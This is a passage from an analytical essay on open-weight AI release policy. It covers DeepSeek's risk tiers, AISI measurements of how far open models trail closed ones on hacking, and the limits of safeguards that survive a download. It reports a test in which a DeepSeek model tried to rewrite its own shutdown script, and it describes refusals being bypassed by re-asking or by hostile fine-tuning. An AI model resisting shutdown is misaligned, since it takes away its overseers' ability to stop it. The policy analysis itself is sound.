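| L2 | Level with or above that model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, further safeguards, tests without service filters, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | A documented safety margin below the red line, and the committee's approval |

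A red line here is a level of risk that the company won't accept. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), at L2 the company must prefer safeguards that still work after release and consider releasing the model in stages.

DeepSeek assigns a model separate tiers for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. 赵 (2026) notes in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* that the model's overall ranking does not affect these tiers. This is sensible, because a model with average scores overall could still be the best open model at manipulating people. In each area the company asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available for that form of release reduce the risk enough.

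A test by the research organisation Concordia AI shows why approval to host a model shouldn't count as approval to release its weights. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the service's filters and 12% of the time with them. Only the 40% figure is relevant to someone running a downloaded copy, so DeepSeek will test every open-weight candidate without the filters. This is less demanding than what OpenAI did, because removing the filters leaves the refusals trained into the model, which hostile fine-tuning can also remove.

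DeepSeek's policy sets no numerical limits and relies on expert judgement, so two careful reviewers could reach different conclusions from the same results. DeepSeek also doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for top-tier models. It keeps the people who test models separate from those who manage releases, and each model card must give the reasons for publication. But its ethics committee includes managers and product staff, who have an interest in releasing models. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 刘 (2026) doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

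DeepSeek has stated conditions for open release that others can hold it to. In February 2026, *Beyond the Binary* proposed tiered releases and found no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should publish the weights of advanced models.

### When the comparison keeps moving

Comparing a new model only with the best existing one can miss a large total increase in capability, because each release can raise the baseline for the next. Suppose the best open agent can complete half of simulated ten-hour frauds, and developers take turns publishing models that each raise that length by 10%. Each increase looks small, but after 15 releases the length is about 42 hours, which is past the 40-hour threshold.

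DeepSeek's policy guards against part of this, since a model that matches the strongest open one has to go through a red-line analysis. A model just below it doesn't, even if the strongest open model is over the red line. One developer who carelessly makes such a model open could therefore loosen the requirements for everyone who uses this kind of rule. The threshold for the top tier also moves, so a model that counts as L3 today could be L2 next month because OpenAI or Anthropic has released something better, although the model itself is no safer.

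The moving comparison is defensible because, once an equally dangerous model is on thousands of hard drives, withholding another one protects few people and denies legitimate users its benefits. But a comparison based only on ability would miss the added risk from a cheaper model. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far. If a later model matched GLM-5.2's ability at V4-Pro's price, an attacker could make about 39 attempts for the price of one with GLM-5.2.

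A developer can fix most of this by comparing a model both with today's best open model and with what people could do on a fixed date, such as the start of 2026. It should also keep an absolute threshold, as OpenAI did. DeepSeek's policy has a version of the second comparison. According to 程, the company records both the marginal and the cumulative contribution of a model to each harm. The cumulative record will reveal a series of small increases only if the company keeps the same starting point.

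### How far open models lag behind

Government testers have measured the lag between closed and open models most carefully for hacking. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short hacking tasks, on which the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 was closer to Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. AISI had earlier used external data to estimate a lag of four to eight months for AI abilities in general.

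Kimi K3 appeared that same month. In the joint British and American test, it scored 32% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 software flaws that a model has to turn into working attacks. GLM-5.2 had scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On the 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the leading American models reached step 28.5 on average.

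Moonshot AI published the weights of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with Mythos 5, Anthropic's model from June, on new simulated networks with stronger defences. On one small company network, Martin reports, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all. There were too few attempts to show which model is better, as Kimi K3.1 Pro's true success rate on the first network could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But the results do support AISI's conclusion that the lag has stayed about the same.

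The two Kimi results are compatible because the testers used different closed models for comparison. In July, they compared Kimi K3 with the newest closed models and found it "significantly below" the frontier. In December, they found that its successor, K3.1 Pro, matched Mythos 5, a leading American model released five months before K3.1 Pro's weights. Neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete AISI's hardest network, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both completed. The significance of a claim that an open model has "caught up" therefore depends on which closed model it was compared with.

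AISI may have slightly underestimated the open models in July, because it made no special effort to improve their performance. But its simulated networks have no human defenders, so finishing one doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company. AISI also cautions against applying its July findings to abilities other than hacking. The lag may matter less for fraud, where a model well behind the frontier can still be profitable.

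### What defenders can do in those months

The lag between closed and open models gives defenders some warning, because what a leading closed model can do today roughly predicts what models anyone can download will be able to do next year. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match today's leading closed models in 2027.

A software company with access to the closed model can use it to find and fix flaws in its own code before a comparable open model is available. Suppose the model could find 1,000 flaws and the company can fix 150 a month. With five months' access before then, the company fixes 750 of them, but if access comes two months late, it fixes only 450. A bank could similarly simulate frauds with a leading hosted model, learn what the conversations and payments look like, and start delaying large first payments to new recipients before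 an open model can run such frauds cheaply.

The warning only helps people who can use it. Customers also have to install the fixes, and some old equipment never receives any. Tighter restrictions on a dangerous model leave fewer defenders able to prepare with it, a problem the June order creates for organisations outside the United States. Attackers can also reach the closed model during these months, as the hackers who used Claude in 2025 showed.

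Defenders also benefit once the weights are public. They can run the model on their own machines without sending private code to a supplier, and adapt it to their own systems. Whether this outweighs what attackers gain depends on how quickly each side can act. An email provider can update a filter for everyone at once, so defenders may have the advantage against email fraud. A hospital with 15-year-old equipment is in a much worse position because it can't update its systems as quickly.

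### Safeguards that survive a download

At present, an open model's refusals do little to stop a determined user. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but AISI got around this by asking again. According to Martin, Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an evaluation in which GLM-5.2 was only months behind the leading models in ability but far behind them in safety.

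Developers can try to keep a model from learning dangerous material by leaving it out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on text filtered to remove information relevant to biological weapons. The models kept their other abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, far more than earlier methods had withstood. But they could still use dangerous information given in the prompt. This is a serious limitation for agents with a web browser, because they can look up the information that was filtered out.

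Filtering training data is also a poor fit for the three skills, because developers can filter out a narrow body of knowledge far more easily than a general skill. The text from which a model learns to plan a hospital's move also helps it plan a fraud, and a model that had never seen persuasive writing would be bad at much of what people want it for.

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a model hard to retrain. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues simulated fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusted the model so that the attacks failed. Later that year, Qi, Wei and colleagues showed in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that small changes to the attack could defeat this and similar methods. Such training might still make misuse harder. But a developer can't recall released weights if the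 method fails, so it shouldn't rely on the method in a release decision until outsiders have seriously tried to break it.

### The arguments for and against open release

Open weights have several well-supported benefits. AISI researchers use them for safety work that requires access to a model's internals, such as the steering experiments on test awareness. A law firm or clinic can run an open model without its clients' data leaving the building. A business that depends on a particular version can keep using it, whereas a company that hosts a model may change or withdraw it.

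Open models also put pressure on prices. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) describes closed American models facing cheaper competitors that customers can run themselves. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt and Nong (2025) expect the spread of Chinese open models to change who has access to AI and whom they depend on for it.

The main argument against open release is that a mistake is permanent. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. People discovered after its release that it could produce images of child sexual abuse, and withdrawing it didn't remove the copies already in circulation. The article acknowledges that there are few documented cases of serious harm from DeepSeek's models, but this is probably less reassuring than it seems. Much of the public evidence about misuse of Claude exists because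 Anthropic could see the accounts involved. A developer can't see what someone does with an open model on a private computer, so fewer cases would come to light even if misuse were equally common.

In the United States, much of the debate is about who supplies the models. On 20 November 2026, the chairs of two House committees published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). It found that this use is already widespread, that much of it is hard to track, and that companies choose the models for their low cost, flexibility and near-frontier performance. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the report's examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and the owner of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs compare the models to Huawei equipment, which American network operators bought because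 it was cheap and then spent years removing. They also warn that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary tests may miss.

The Huawei comparison fits only partly. A company can run downloaded weights without any connection to their developer, and it can usually replace a model more easily than a phone mast. But a hidden flaw in the weights would be in every copy, and switching costs more the further a company has adapted its systems to a model.

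The chairs' report first recommends building an American open model, because the United States has none that competes on both price and performance. The report therefore does not oppose open weights as such. An American model with published weights would reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers, but a fraudster could use it as easily as a Chinese one. The chairs also claim that much of China's progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. If they are right, hosting a model instead of publishing its weights only delays the spread of its abilities, since rivals can train on its answers.

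A developer that is unsure can host a model first and publish the weights later. Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but waited only about a month. A longer wait would give the developer time to see how people misuse the model and defenders time to prepare. In the fraud example, if criminals using the hosted version still needed ten hours of their own work per target after four months of hosting, and hostile fine-tuning didn't reduce that time by much, the developer would have a fair case for publishing. If fine-tuning cut the time to 15 minutes, the model would have crossed the threshold, and the developer should keep it hosted even if a rival was about to publish a similar model.
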